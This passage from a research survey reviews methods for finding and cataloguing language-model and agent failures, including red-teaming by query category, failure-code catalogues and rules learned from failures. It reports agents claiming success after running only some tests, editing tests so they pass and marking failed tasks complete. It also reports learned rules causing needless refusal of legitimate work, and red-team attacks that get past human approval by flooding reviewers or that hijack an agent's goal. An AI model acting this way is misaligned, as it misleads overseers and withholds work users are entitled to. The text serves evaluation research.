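The methods above need a collection of failures to start from. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi et al., 2026) searches for the descriptions directly and creates test cases along the way. Each description is a category of user queries, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." The search looks for categories in which ordinary questions often lead a model to break a principle of good character, such as not being sexist. A category is more useful than a single successful attack because real users will never type that exact attack, but some will ask questions that fall in the category.

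The search relies on three kinds of trained models. To build the first two, the researchers collected 1.4 million real queries and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet list ten attributes of each. They trained a *category generator* to produce realistic combinations of attributes, called categories, and a *query generator* to write realistic queries that fit a given category. The third kind is a scoring model, one for each principle, which estimates how badly a response breaks that principle. To score a category, the program writes 16 queries that fit it, sends them to the target model and averages the scores of the responses.

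Rahn and colleagues compare two search algorithms. *Category-Level RL* uses reinforcement learning to make the category generator more likely to produce high-scoring categories, but leaves the query generator unchanged so that the queries stay natural. *Query-Category Iteration* involves no training. It keeps the five worst exchanges found so far, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes five attributes that their queries share. The program then tries queries that fit only some of those attributes, along with queries from random categories, and updates the five worst exchanges. Attributes that don't contribute to the violations tend to drop out over the rounds.

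The researchers ran the full comparison on 24 of the 84 possible combinations of seven models and 12 principles. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on all 12 principles, and Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-30B and GPT-4.1-Mini on four each. The other three models, all Claude models, appear only in examples and follow-up tests. Each search could send up to 102,400 queries to the target, and the baseline tested random categories with the same limit. The table gives the average score of the best category found.

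| Target model and principle | Random categories | Category-Level RL | Query-Category Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AI supremacy | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, illegal activity | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini, AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini, illegal activity | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |

Both algorithms beat random search in every combination. Reinforcement learning finished ahead on 11 of the 12 principles for Llama, while Query-Category Iteration found good categories with fewer queries. The scores have no natural unit and are comparable only within a principle, so they don't show how often the model misbehaves.

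The highest-scoring categories can be the least informative. For the principle against abusing the user, reinforcement learning found a category for GPT-4.1-Mini with more than ten attributes, including strong profanity in Spanish and an explicit instruction to be rude. The model insulted the user, as instructed. To find more surprising failures, the researchers added a filter that gives the lowest possible score to queries with overly explicit requests for bad behaviour. The scores in the table come from searches without this filter.

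With the filter, they found that GPT-4.1-Mini recommended improvised blades and lockpicks when users asked for lists of prison survival tools. Claude Opus 4.1 suggested staging car accidents for insurance money when asked for ideas in the "grey market" for cars, a term for trade that is unofficial but legal. Other examples are more debatable. When users asked for a casual essay in Chinese about the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 reminisced about its childhood, which counts as breaching the principle that the assistant should not imply it has a life history. But someone who requests such an essay may well expect an invented narrator, and a flawed principle or scoring model will produce flawed categories.

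Rahn and colleagues built their generators from only the opening message of each conversation, so the resulting categories describe what users ask. Describing failures that develop over many tool calls requires categories of what agents do.

### Finding the faults in a fluent description

A well-written description can combine two separate errors. In "Constraint Drift in Relational Schema Design", a failure mode reported by Huang and colleagues, a model designing a database stores an author's name in the books table even though it has also created an authors table. It also writes automatic checks that refer to other tables, which most database systems cannot enforce. Either mistake can happen without the other, and they need different corrections. The one example printed with the description contains both, so it doesn't show whether they usually occur together.

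A developer can check whether a description combines two failure modes by splitting it into single statements and having a judge mark each one on every failure in the cluster. Suppose that out of 20 failures, 11 have the duplicated name, 11 have the unenforceable check and only two have both. These are two failure modes that share a subject. If 18 of the 20 had both, one description would be justified. Zhong and colleagues prevented the problem by cutting off each proposal at its first comma or full stop, because a verifier can't give one clear answer about two statements.

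Passing cases that fit a description show that it is too broad. One category from Rahn and colleagues consists of Russian queries that ask for a set number of drawbacks of Paris, based on tourists' complaints. Claude 3.5 Haiku often answered with complaints about "aggressive migrants". A judge found that responses to 29.2 percent of the queries portrayed migrants as a problem, so a rule that predicted this failure for every query in the category would be wrong about seven times in ten. The category is still worth investigating because that failure rate is far too high.

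Similar categories produced the failure less often. The researchers replaced each of the four attributes with five alternatives, such as Rome for Paris or Polish for Russian, and all 20 replacements lowered the rate. In a separate test, they broadened the car-market category by removing attributes at random, and its scores fell steadily. A developer therefore has to consider both a category's failure rate and its share of real traffic. If one query in 10,000 fits a category and 29.2 percent of those fail, the category produces about 29 failures per million queries. A category that covers one query in 100 produces 50, even if only 0.5 percent of its queries fail.

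Even a description that separates the cases well can have the wrong meaning. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, the best system's closest description correlated strongly with the human one but meant something else in 7 of the 54 tasks. They give the example of "people need shelter" when the correct description is "there is an earthquake". More cases of the same kind won't reveal the mistake, since the two descriptions agree on nearly all of them. The developer needs cases where the descriptions differ, such as a flood that leaves people homeless or an earthquake that damages nothing.

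Explanations of why a model fails need the most caution. The database description ends by attributing both errors to "pattern-matching against common schema templates", but Huang and colleagues report no test of that cause. Their annotators could compare the description with the failures, which show what the model wrote but not why. Rahn and colleagues are more careful, saying only that they suspect separate training datasets taught the models accidental associations between topics, languages and styles.

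Some explanations make testable predictions. If the database model copies common templates, it should make fewer of these mistakes on tasks whose structure fits no template, provided those tasks are otherwise no harder. Until someone runs that test, the developer can delete the sentence about the cause and keep the description of the error.

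## Building a catalogue of failure codes for agents

A description such as "the agent pays a refund to a customer it has not yet verified" summarises failures that somebody has already read. To find out whether the fault becomes rarer next month, people or judges have to recognise it in new runs and count it the same way each time. Failure codes make this possible because each definition comes with a description of the evidence, called an *evidence pattern*. For the shop's agent, one code might be:

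- **Name:** Refund_Before_Verification
- **Definition:** The agent pays a refund before it has checked the customer's identity.
- **Evidence pattern:** A refund call with no successful identity check earlier in the trace.

The word "earlier" makes the code cover F3, where the check came too late, and requiring a refund call excludes P4, where no money moved. A program could apply this code, but many codes need a reader. One real example is a code for coding agents that run only some of the tests and report that everything passed. A catalogue is a set of codes, and a single trace may receive several.

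### Catalogues written by people

MAST (2025) is a catalogue of fourteen failure modes for systems in which several agents work together. Its developers, who include some of the researchers behind AdaMAST, drew the modes from hundreds of annotated traces. People read traces and named what went wrong, then labelled the same traces separately and revised the definitions where their labels differed. The modes fall into three groups: faults of system design, such as repeating a finished step; faults between agents, such as withholding information; and faults of verification, such as stopping too early.

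Microsoft's catalogue relies more on security experience. The company's red team collected failures from attacks on its own agents and then consulted other teams (Microsoft, *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents*, 2025). The first version still consisted largely of predicted failures. The June 2026 revision added seven categories after a year of red-teaming deployed agents (Microsoft, *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, 2026).

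Some of the additions reflect new technology. For instance, agents that operate a computer through its screen can obey text too small for a person to notice. Another addition, "goal hijacking", separates attacks that redirect an agent's goal from attacks that take over the whole agent, which the old category did not clearly distinguish. "Session context contamination" means planting information early in a session to bias later steps, each of which may look normal. The weakness that red-teamers exploited most consistently was already in the first version. They got around human approval, for example by sending so many requests that reviewers stopped reading them. All seven additions concern security, so they will help a red team find attacks it has not tried but are less useful to a developer whose agent forgets to verify an honest customer.

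*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covers an even narrower set of failures. It uses 3,211 failed runs to classify what goes wrong when agents debate an answer over several rounds. Failures to reach a sound consensus or recover from an error outnumbered isolated mistakes in the first round. A code for ignoring a correct minority would be valuable for these debates, but the shop couldn't use it because it has only one agent.

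### Measuring agreement with kappa

If two people apply the same code to different runs, its counts mean little. The usual measure of consistency is *Cohen's kappa*, which compares the agreement between two annotators with the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two annotators check 100 traces for Refund_Before_Verification. Both apply the code to 10 traces, neither applies it to 80, and each applies it to 5 that the other doesn't, so they agree on 90 percent. Each uses the code on 15 percent of traces. Two people labelling at random at that rate would agree on 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 74.5 percent, mostly by both leaving the code off. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745),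 or about 0.61. If each annotator had used the code on half the traces, the same 90 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

MAST's expert annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, but careful experts can agree much less. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts scored 0.398 on a version of kappa for larger groups when they judged whether collaborating agents had confirmed the facts they were relying on. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language model judges could also disagree about the exact type of failure, even with identical inputs and failure definitions.

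### How AdaMAST drafts and tests a catalogue

AdaMAST, from Cemri and colleagues, builds a catalogue of failure codes for one agent system from that system's own traces, without human labels. It sorts the codes by the repair needed: a change to the software around the agents (system-level), a change to one agent's job (role-specific), or better knowledge of the subject (domain-specific). The researchers set only these three categories in advance.

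In the *analysis* phase, a language model reads a sample of traces and describes the subject, its common errors and the roles of the agents. An ordinary program also looks for events such as loops, refusals and tool errors. During *curation*, the model proposes codes for each division in two separate passes. *Consolidation* removes duplicates, repairs names and rejects codes with no support in the traces. Drafting takes 17 model calls if all three divisions have codes and nothing needs repair. Across 203 recorded drafts, the median number of codes fell from 24 to 20.

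The draft must then pass an *agreement gate*. Four language models annotate five traces held back for this purpose. Each model lists the errors it finds, and the group keeps those that at least two found. The models assign each error to a division, choose a code, and discuss their disagreements for at most two rounds. The catalogue passes if kappa, averaged over all pairs of annotators, is at least 0.75 and coverage is at least 0.70. The coverage requirement stops a catalogue from passing just because it omits the errors that are hard to classify. If the catalogue fails, AdaMAST merges overlapping codes, adds codes for errors that fit none, or relabels codes with unclear boundaries. It then repeats the test on five more traces, for up to five rounds.

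This test is easier to pass than the threshold suggests. The kappa measures agreement on the broad area of a failure, so two annotators can choose different codes within an area and still count as agreeing. The annotators also settle on a list of errors before classifying them and share a growing file of decision rules and worked examples, so their labels are far from independent. Five traces will also rarely contain every code.

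### Why agreement does not establish the cause

Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that the gate shows only that annotators can apply the codes consistently. To test whether the codes match human judgement, they used TRAIL, a test set of 117 agent runs that four software engineers had labelled with 20 hand-written categories. A panel of four language models labelled the same runs twice, once with TRAIL's categories and once with 29 codes from AdaMAST. The researchers then grouped both sets of labels into three broad areas: reasoning, planning and system failures.

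Agreement with the experts (kappa) was 0.682 for AdaMAST's codes and 0.516 for the hand-written categories. The experts' own vocabulary did worse, which is odd but encouraging for AdaMAST. However, the 0.682 comes from treating an area as present if any one of the four models reported it. Requiring two models lowered kappa to 0.500, and requiring three lowered it to 0.307. With two models required, a fuller procedure in which the models had to cite evidence and discuss their labels reached 0.725.

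Agreement was much weaker on TRAIL's exact categories. The ranges below come from that fuller procedure.

| Kappa between | Broad area | Exact category |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models | 0.67 to 0.81 | 0.59 to 0.79 |
| Each model and the experts | 0.54 to 0.74 | 0.30 to 0.33 |

The models agreed with one another about the exact category far more than they agreed with the experts. The gap is partly an artefact, because the models had discussed their answers and AdaMAST's codes were not designed to reproduce TRAIL's categories. Still, anyone who saw only the top row would have trusted the labels too much. Models with similar training can share a misreading, and an evidence pattern can lead them all to the same mistake.

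Even perfect agreement with experts would not show why the agent failed. Suppose every annotator applies Refund_Before_Verification to F1, F2 and F3 and to none of the passing runs, so kappa is 1. The agent may have skipped the check because its instructions never mentioned it, because the identity service was down, or because the model had learned to hurry when customers complain. The code is consistent with all three explanations, and each calls for a different repair.

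AdaMAST's divisions add a guess about the cause, since calling a code role-specific implies that changing the role will help. The developer can test that prediction only by making the change and running the agent again. In one experiment, a program repeatedly rewrote a team of agents that solved olympiad problems, using AdaMAST's codes as feedback. One code was for conflicting answers from parallel branches, and the next version of the team used its verifier to adjust the scores of answers instead of simply accepting or rejecting them. The team's score on practice problems rose from 0.50 to 0.55, a gain of one problem out of 20, but the new version contained other changes too. Cemri and colleagues rightly decline to treat this as a causal test.

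### Choosing between a fixed and an induced catalogue

The clearest comparison with MAST uses 50 software-repair tasks. At set points, the agent paused, checked its recent steps for failures and repaired any it found. The versions differed only in the guidance for this check. The SWE-agent figures come from one run of each version with GPT-5, and the Claude Code figures are averages over three runs with Claude Haiku 4.5.

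| Guidance for the check | SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| No added check | 50% | 64.0% |
| Free-text reflection | 60% | not run |
| MAST | 68% | 67.3% |
| AdaMAST | 70% | 70.7% |

With SWE-agent, both catalogues clearly beat free-text reflection. AdaMAST solved 35 tasks and MAST 34, a difference too small to show which is better from a single run. AdaMAST's lead was a little larger with Claude Code, and larger still when the catalogues were used to choose among five recorded attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. There, AdaMAST beat MAST by 4.5 and 3.4 points for two agents, and by 1.1 points for a third, where there was little room for improvement.

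When a program rewrote the agents, AdaMAST's codes also led to better agents than free-text criticism did on all five test sets, by 3.5 to 7.5 points. On the largest set, with 655 olympiad problems, the final agents scored 91.9 percent with AdaMAST, 89.5 percent with MAST and 87.9 percent with free text. However, three of the five sets had only 30 or 40 problems. In a smaller experiment, the researchers presented the same diagnosis either as codes or as ordinary prose. Prose averaged 61.1 percent and codes 56.7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The format therefore probably matters less than having a diagnosis that a developer can reuse.

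One argument for induced catalogues is that they share few codes across domains. Cemri and colleagues compared catalogues from six domains using the *Jaccard index*, which divides the number of codes two catalogues share by the number of distinct codes across both. The average was 0.14, about what two catalogues of 20 codes would score if they shared five (5 of 35 distinct codes). When they grouped the codes into broad families, such as looping or running out of context, the overlap rose to 0.50. So a fixed list can cover many general faults, but it will miss something like a physics derivation that breaks a conservation law. Some of the difference may also be accidental, because a model could produce different codes from the same traces on a second attempt.

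A catalogue specific to the task does not always work better. On Terminal-Bench, a program chose among attempts about as well with codes derived from olympiad mathematics as with codes derived from Terminal-Bench itself. The program relied heavily on general features of each trace, such as the number of errors, and could ignore codes that did not help.

Induced catalogues also make progress harder to track. As the olympiad agents changed, AdaMAST revised their catalogue from 36 codes to 16. If two codes merge, their combined count can't be compared with either of the old ones, and a new code has no earlier counts until somebody relabels the old traces. Hand-written catalogues have the same problem when they are revised, as Microsoft's was, but less often. A sensible compromise is to start with a fixed catalogue, collect the failures that none of its codes fit, and induce extra codes from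 those. The developer should number each version and keep a sample of old traces to relabel whenever the codes change.

### Common codes and informative codes

The most frequent code in a catalogue may do little to explain why runs fail. Cemri and colleagues had a judge label 150 Claude Code sessions from the software-repair study, 51 of which had failed. The results for two of the codes were very different.

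| Code | Failures covered | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reports success after running only some tests | 25 of 51 | 36 of 99 |
| Changes files unrelated to the repair | 11 of 51 | 1 of 99 |

Sessions with the first code failed 41 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for all sessions. The habit is worth discouraging, but it is a weak predictor of failure. The second code appeared in just 12 sessions, and 11 of them failed. Ranking by frequency alone would place it far below the first. A catalogue should therefore record how often each code appears in passing sessions as well as in failing ones.

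Working through a catalogue can also bias a judge. In another experiment, models predicted whether a run had succeeded, with a catalogue of codes in the prompt. Requiring them to check the run against every code before answering lowered their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on successes and on failures) by 0.13 to 0.24 on a set of mathematics problems. The models found real but minor flaws in the working and wrongly concluded that successful runs had failed. Judges should record codes and overall success as separate decisions.

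### Testing each finding on every trace

A person who reads a few dozen traces can notice a pattern but can't tell how common it is in thousands of others. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Scale AI that measures how common each pattern it reports is. The system produces findings about one collection of traces, and a developer could then turn the findings into codes.

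The traces stay in a *data layer*, a Python environment where language-model agents can search them, extract features and calculate statistics. The agents see mostly summaries, so the collection can be far larger than any one agent could read at once. An Orchestrator agent receives a question, such as why runs fail, and sends out two kinds of helper. A Scout reads a small sample and proposes hypotheses. An Investigator takes one hypothesis, checks it on every trace and marks it confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. This resembles the proposer and verifier from Zhong and colleagues, but the Investigator can write its own analysis code and compare any groups of runs. Each confirmed finding includes references to examples and a *prevalence*, the share of traces in a named group that show the pattern.

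On difficult academic questions, the agent had used Python for 112 of its wrong answers. In 94 of these, or 84 percent, the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model. An audit confirmed the 112 from the recorded results but could not confirm the 94, because deciding whether a mathematical model is wrong takes judgement. A prevalence estimate is thus only as reliable as the language model that labels the traces. The cited traces and quotations are also worth spot-checking. All 951 cited traces in the audit of two test sets existed, but only 62.0 percent of the quotations on one set and 41.2 percent on the other matched the traces word for word.

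Some patterns are visible only across many runs. In a shorter account, also titled *Insights Generator*, Manglik, Chatrath and Xue (2026) describe 17 spreadsheet runs in which the agent changed the same Excel setting to fix a problem. The change looked reasonable each time, but all 17 runs failed. They also report that, on a set of app-based tasks, the agent had marked the task complete in 50 of 51 failed runs. This is a good reason to ignore the agent's own report of success, but it doesn't help detect failures, because the agent presumably marks successful runs complete too.

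Scale AI also tested whether the reports help people repair an agent. Twelve professional engineers had 90 minutes to improve the software around a spreadsheet agent. Six received a report from Insights Generator, and six received one from Claude Code with helper agents, which divided the work similarly but had no data layer. The original agent passed 27.0 percent of 100 held-out tasks. The average rose to 57.4 percent for engineers with the Insights Generator report and 43.2 percent for those with the Claude Code report. This 14.2-point difference is statistically significant (p = 0.016), but with so few engineers, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 25 points.

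The company that built the system ran this experiment, but it did not tell the engineers where their reports came from. A bigger limitation is that everyone in a group read the same report, so one unusually good or bad report could account for much of the difference. No group worked without a report either, so it is unclear how much the engineers would have achieved without one. An automated version of the experiment suggests they could have achieved a lot. A coding agent that saw neither traces nor a report raised the pass rate from 41–44 percent to an average of 78 percent over two trials. With reports from Insights Generator, it reached 84 percent.

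The benefit nearly disappeared on APEX-Agents, a set of long professional tasks. Eight engineers with Insights Generator reports raised the score from 19.4 to 20.5 percent, while eight with the comparison reports ended at 18.4 percent. The difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Analysis with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $17 per report for the spreadsheet traces and $174 for these longer ones. GLM-5.3 Flash, a cheaper model with downloadable weights, reduced the cost for the longer traces to $19. On the spreadsheet tasks, a coding agent that read the raw traces reached 83 percent in the one trial that included it, compared with 88 percent for Insights Generator. A developer who mainly wants a better agent could therefore reasonably start with the raw traces. The full analysis is easier to justify when a decision depends on how common a fault is.

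## Having a language model write conditional rules

A failure code lets people count a fault, but it gives the agent no guidance when the same situation comes up again. A conditional rule states when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exceptions, and what to do instead. For the shop's agent, one rule might be "When a customer asks for a refund, do not pay it before verifying the customer. If verification fails, pass the case to a person." A language model can draft such rules from recorded failures or from the agent's existing instructions.

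### Turning 461 failures into 15 rules

*AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2027) learns rules from the failures of coding agents. The failures come from *ABTest* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026), which started with 400 problems that users had reported with three command-line coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In one report, a user asked Gemini CLI to tidy a folder, and the agent claimed without evidence that it had lost the files. The researchers separated the workflow in each report from the operation that went wrong. A language model then recombined the workflows and operations into 647 new tasks, all set in Click, an open-source Python project.

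Each task was run on five combinations of agent and model. Automatic checks flagged 1,573 anomalies, and manual review confirmed 642 of them (40.8 percent). Mining the raw flags would therefore have meant learning mostly from false failures. The reviewers classed 368 of the confirmed failures as minor and 134 as critical.

AgentGuard, Dai and Wang's system, first reduces each failure to a *finding* with five parts: context, action, outcome, support and stage. Suppose an agent is told to fix a bug in the source code without changing the tests, but it edits a failing test to make it pass. The context is the instruction and the failed test, the action is the edit, and the outcome is a weaker test and an unfixed bug. The support is the instruction, the test output and the record of changed lines. The stage is the part of the work where the failure happened, in this case changing and validating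 the project. AgentGuard uses a finding only if the action, outcome and support are all visible in the trace, so a general remark such as "the agent was careless with tests" can't become a rule.

Each finding then becomes a candidate rule with five fields.

| Field | Where it comes from | Rule for the edited test |
|---|---|---|
| When | The context | The task calls for a source-code fix and a test exposes the bug |
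| DoNot | The action | Alter the test to get past the failure |
| Unless | Cases where the task permits the action | The task explicitly asks for a corrected test |
| Instead | The smallest alternative that avoids the outcome | Fix the code and rerun the test |
| ApplyAt | The stage | Changing and validating the project |

Without the Unless field, the rule would stop the agent from repairing a test that is itself wrong. AgentGuard replaces file names and error messages with general terms, but only where this doesn't change the rule's scope.

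At this point there are 461 candidates, one for each failure, and many overlap. AgentGuard merges them in three ways, repeating the process until nothing changes:

- **Duplicate removal** combines two rules that forbid the same action at the same stage, under compatible conditions, and prescribe the same response. The merged rule keeps the evidence for both.
- **Subsumption** lets a general rule absorb a specific one if it covers the same cases without forbidding anything else that is legitimate. "Never edit a test" could not absorb the rule in the table, because it would also block tasks that ask for a corrected test.
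- **Conflict resolution** keeps rules apart when they prescribe different responses to what looks like the same action. If one rule recommends retrying a failed command and another recommends stopping, their conditions need narrowing, perhaps to temporary network faults and to commands that don't exist.

A rule is kept only if the traces contain evidence for it, it offers a clear alternative, and it doesn't interfere with legitimate work. The agent must also be able to observe the rule's trigger before acting. "Do not make a change that will break the build" fails this last requirement because the agent finds out whether the build breaks only after making the change.

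Fifteen rules remained. One requires the agent to diagnose a failed command before making a single limited correction, and another requires it to check the exact targets before changing files. There are few enough rules to read, but the full versions are much longer than these summaries, with detailed preconditions and exceptions. To keep the prompt short, AgentGuard sorts the rules into five groups by type of action, and the agent loads only those relevant to its current instruction.

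Dai and Wang call the process automatic, but they don't name the model that wrote the rules or say whether people edited them. They also don't report how many of the 461 failures each rule accounts for, so how many the rules cover in total is unknown.

### What the rules changed

Before writing any rules, Dai and Wang set aside 100 of the 382 tasks that had produced the failures, so no task was used both to write the rules and to test them. Each task contains one planted problem, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction, alongside legitimate work that the agent should still finish. Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each of the 100 tasks three times with the rules and three times without them, for 300 runs per condition. The last column gives the difference in percentage points with its 95 percent interval.

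| Outcome | Without rules | With rules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% | −42.3 (−51.7 to −33.0) |
| Planted problem handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% | +37.7 (28.3 to 47.0) |
| All feasible legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% | −7.0 (−17.0 to 3.0) |
| Legitimate work needlessly refused or abandoned | 0% | 19.3% | +19.3 (12.7 to 26.7) |
| Full success | 21.7% | 35.0% | +13.3 (5.3 to 21.7) |

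Full success means the agent behaved normally throughout, handled the planted problem and finished everything else that was feasible. The gain is large for a change that raised the average cost of a run by only 2.5 percent, from $0.158 to $0.162. But nearly two thirds of the runs with rules did not fully succeed, and on 33 of the 100 tasks the agent behaved abnormally both with and without the rules.

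The main drawback is over-refusal, where the agent encounters a planted problem and then abandons work it could safely have done. The fall in completed legitimate work is not statistically significant (p = 0.199), but the interval includes a loss of up to 17 points. The average also understates how often the rules interfered with legitimate work. Reviewers who compared individual runs found lost legitimate work in 55 of the 300 runs with rules, while the number of runs that completed all such work fell by only 21. The reviewers also credited the rules with preventing abnormal behaviour in 129 runs, 100 of them with no loss of legitimate work.

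These results come from one project and one agent. Every test task contains a deliberate trap, and at least one agent had already failed each task in the earlier study. An agent would meet fewer traps in ordinary work, so the rules would prevent fewer failures, but each needless refusal would do just as much harm. The rules might also work less well for other models. Dai and colleagues ran Claude Code with two Claude models and confirmed 119 failures for one and 87 for the other, with only nine common to both.

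Three reviewers read all 600 traces independently and agreed closely (a multi-annotator kappa of 0.87). But the grading wasn't blind, because the rules appear in the traces and the reviewers knew which runs had them. They may have agreed partly because they all expected the runs with rules to look better.

### When the learned rules are bad

Other researchers have had less success. In *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, Ray and Goyal (2026) had two small, older models, each with about 7 billion parameters, play text games and then write rules from their own runs. Rules written by people raised the success rate from 15.6 to 20.6 percent, so the models could follow good rules, but the rules they wrote themselves did not help. In a separate comparison, the success rate was 16.9 percent with the original prompt, 15.0 percent with rules the models wrote from step-by-step traces, and 11.3 percent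 with rules they wrote from short summaries.

One of the researchers' audits helps explain this. Of 32 rules the models wrote, only seven had a recognisable trigger and a response that made sense across the whole family of games. Nine were too vague to change any decision, nine were based on a misunderstanding of the game, five contained a copied detail such as a particular room, and two were malformed. One rule was to take a coin when a door to the south was open, even if no coin was visible. Ray and Goyal conclude that a usable rule needs a trigger, an action, a scope and an exception, and that the models often lost these when they generalised from a single comparison. AgentGuard's fields require much the same information.

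Testing the rules before use did not reliably catch the bad ones. In another experiment, a rule passed a check on eight practice games, then cut successes from 5 in 20 to 1 in 20. Current models would probably write better rules than these two did, but a developer can check any draft for the same faults.

### Taking rules from the agent's instructions

AgentPex, a tool from Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, takes its rules from the agent's instructions and tool descriptions instead of from failures. The model that extracts the rules may include only what the text explicitly requires or forbids. If it finds no rules of a given type, it must return an empty list instead of adding general good practices.

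The rules fall into four types. Output rules govern what the agent writes, and transition rules govern the order or combination of steps. Argument rules limit the values the agent may pass to a tool. Forbidden edges are pairs of tool calls that must not follow one another. Each pair is recorded with a reason, in a form that a program can check. Language models can also propose rules as logical formulas, which programs can check. For each customer request, AgentPex also predicts a plan and a final state of the database.

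A developer should keep departures from a predicted plan separate from breaches of a written rule. In one airline run, a customer asked the agent to find and cancel duplicate bookings. The agent cancelled the right two, and the run got full marks. AgentPex flagged the run partly because the agent had not looked the bookings up again to confirm the cancellations. Checking again is sensible, since a tool call can fail silently, but that step came from AgentPex's predicted plan.

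Judges score each run from 0 to 100 on each type of rule. The overall score is a weighted average, capped at the lowest score on any critical type:

overall score = min(lowest critical score, weighted average of all scores).

The cap prevents good manners from offsetting a serious breach. The score can still exaggerate a fault, because the model that extracts the instructions may list one instruction under two types. For example, an agent that writes to the customer and calls a tool in the same message could lose marks under both the output and transition types.

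Rule-breaking was only a moderate guide to whether a task failed. An agent can break rules and still get the right result, as happened in 48 of the 58 runs with perfect scores. Across all the runs, the output score averaged 56.9 for failed tasks and 70.2 for successful ones. Its *AUC* for predicting failure was 0.680, meaning that a randomly chosen failed run would score lower than a randomly chosen successful one about 68 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent. Flagging every run with a score below 65 would catch 48 percent of the failures. The AUC doesn't measure how accurately the judges detect violations, because even a perfect judge would find violations in successful runs and miss failures that leave no sign in the conversation.

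The direct evidence on accuracy is limited. Besides the 13 violations that people upheld, Sharma and colleagues checked ten extracted rules against the instructions. Nine were faithful, and the tenth omitted the condition under which it applied. They also picked ten passages from the instructions and found that AgentPex had captured nine, missing only a note about data formatting. All these checks used the telecom tasks. Nine out of ten is encouraging, but with a sample this small, the true rate could be from about 55 percent to almost 100 percent.

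### What each source misses

AgentPex extracts rules from instructions, so it can't find a rule that nobody wrote down. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of instruction files, reports that the most common specific subject of their rules, checking the work before declaring it done, appears in 49.7 percent of projects' instructions. Writing tests appears in 48.2 percent. In about half of these projects, then, an agent that announced success without checking would break no written rule on the subject, but recorded failures of this kind could show that the rule is missing.

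Developers can't learn a rule from failures if no agent has broken it yet. In the AgentPex study, only o4-mini changed accounts without verifying the customer. A developer who collected failures from only the other two models would have had no evidence for the verification rule, the most important security rule in the set, even though it was in the instructions. Red-teaming can add more failures, but only violations that somebody thinks to provoke.

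A rule in the instructions records what the system's owner wants, even if breaking it rarely does harm. Failures provide evidence of harm, but a rule learned from them may forbid something the owner would allow, so a person should approve it first.

Using both sources helps the developer choose a remedy, because they can check whether the instructions already contain each learned rule. If a rule is missing, adding it is an obvious first step. If it is already there, the agent has broken it at least once, so repeating it may achieve little, and having software block the action might work better.

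### Prohibitions and positive guidance

Dai and Wang built their rules around prohibitions partly because *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that coding agents benefit from being told what not to do. The paper's main evidence comes from giving Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, a list of 18 rules and having it attempt 35 software-repair tasks. The pass rate with the full list was 65.7 percent. Zhang and colleagues then removed one rule at a time and measured how the pass rate changed.

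Three rules seemed to help, because removing any one of them lowered the pass rate by more than 5 points. All three were prohibitions. Removing one of them, "do not refactor unrelated code", lowered the pass rate by 20 points. Removing any one of four others raised the pass rate by more than 5 points. All four were positive instructions, such as following the existing code style or reading the test files. The other 11 rules, including two prohibitions, made little difference.

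The split is neat, but the evidence for it is weak. It is statistically significant with a cut-off of 5 points (p = 0.029) but not with a cut-off of 7 or 10. Only the refactoring rule had an individually significant effect, and it would not remain significant after a correction for testing 18 rules. Another experiment conflicts with the split. When Zhang and colleagues applied each rule by itself to 17 tasks that the agent normally solved, the prohibition on installing new dependencies was among the worst, with four failures, even though removing it from the full list had lowered performance by 8.6 points. Chance probably explains some of the failures, since about two of the 17 tasks would fail on a rerun anyway.

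The effect of a rule's wording is also hard to separate from the effect of its subject, because the prohibitions all require the agent to keep its changes small, and the repair tasks reward small changes. To separate the two, researchers would need to write the same rule both ways, for example "do not edit unrelated files" and "edit only the files the issue concerns". The study measured only whether the repair worked, but a company might want a prohibition on deleting customer data even if it lowered the pass rate slightly.

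The content of the rules hardly seemed to matter, which is awkward for anyone who mines rules. The agent passed 50.0 percent of 58 tasks without rules and 63.8 percent with either expert rules or rule files chosen at random from public projects. Even rules for the wrong kind of software appeared to help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that any list of rules makes the model work more carefully.

The rules may not have helped at all, in which case that explanation is unnecessary. The 50.0 percent comes from a single attempt at each task. When the researchers repeated the same tasks without rules, the agent averaged 60.3 percent over three rounds, higher than its result with four of their seven sets of rules. On the 35 tasks in the removal test, the agent passed between 68.6 and 74.3 percent without any rules and 65.7 percent with all 18.

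AgentGuard's 42-point drop in abnormal behaviour is too large to dismiss as noise of this kind. But Dai and Wang did not test a list of random or generic rules, so nobody knows how much of the drop came from basing the rules on the 461 failures. An agent with 15 sensible rules that someone wrote in an afternoon might have done nearly as well. Testing this would take another 300 runs, which would cost about $50 plus the reviewers' time.

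The over-refusals also suggest that a prohibition should come with instructions for what to do instead, because an agent given only the prohibition may abandon the task. The Instead field is meant to prevent this, but the 58 runs with needless refusals show that it often needs to cover the rest of the task as well as the blocked step.

### Retiring old rules

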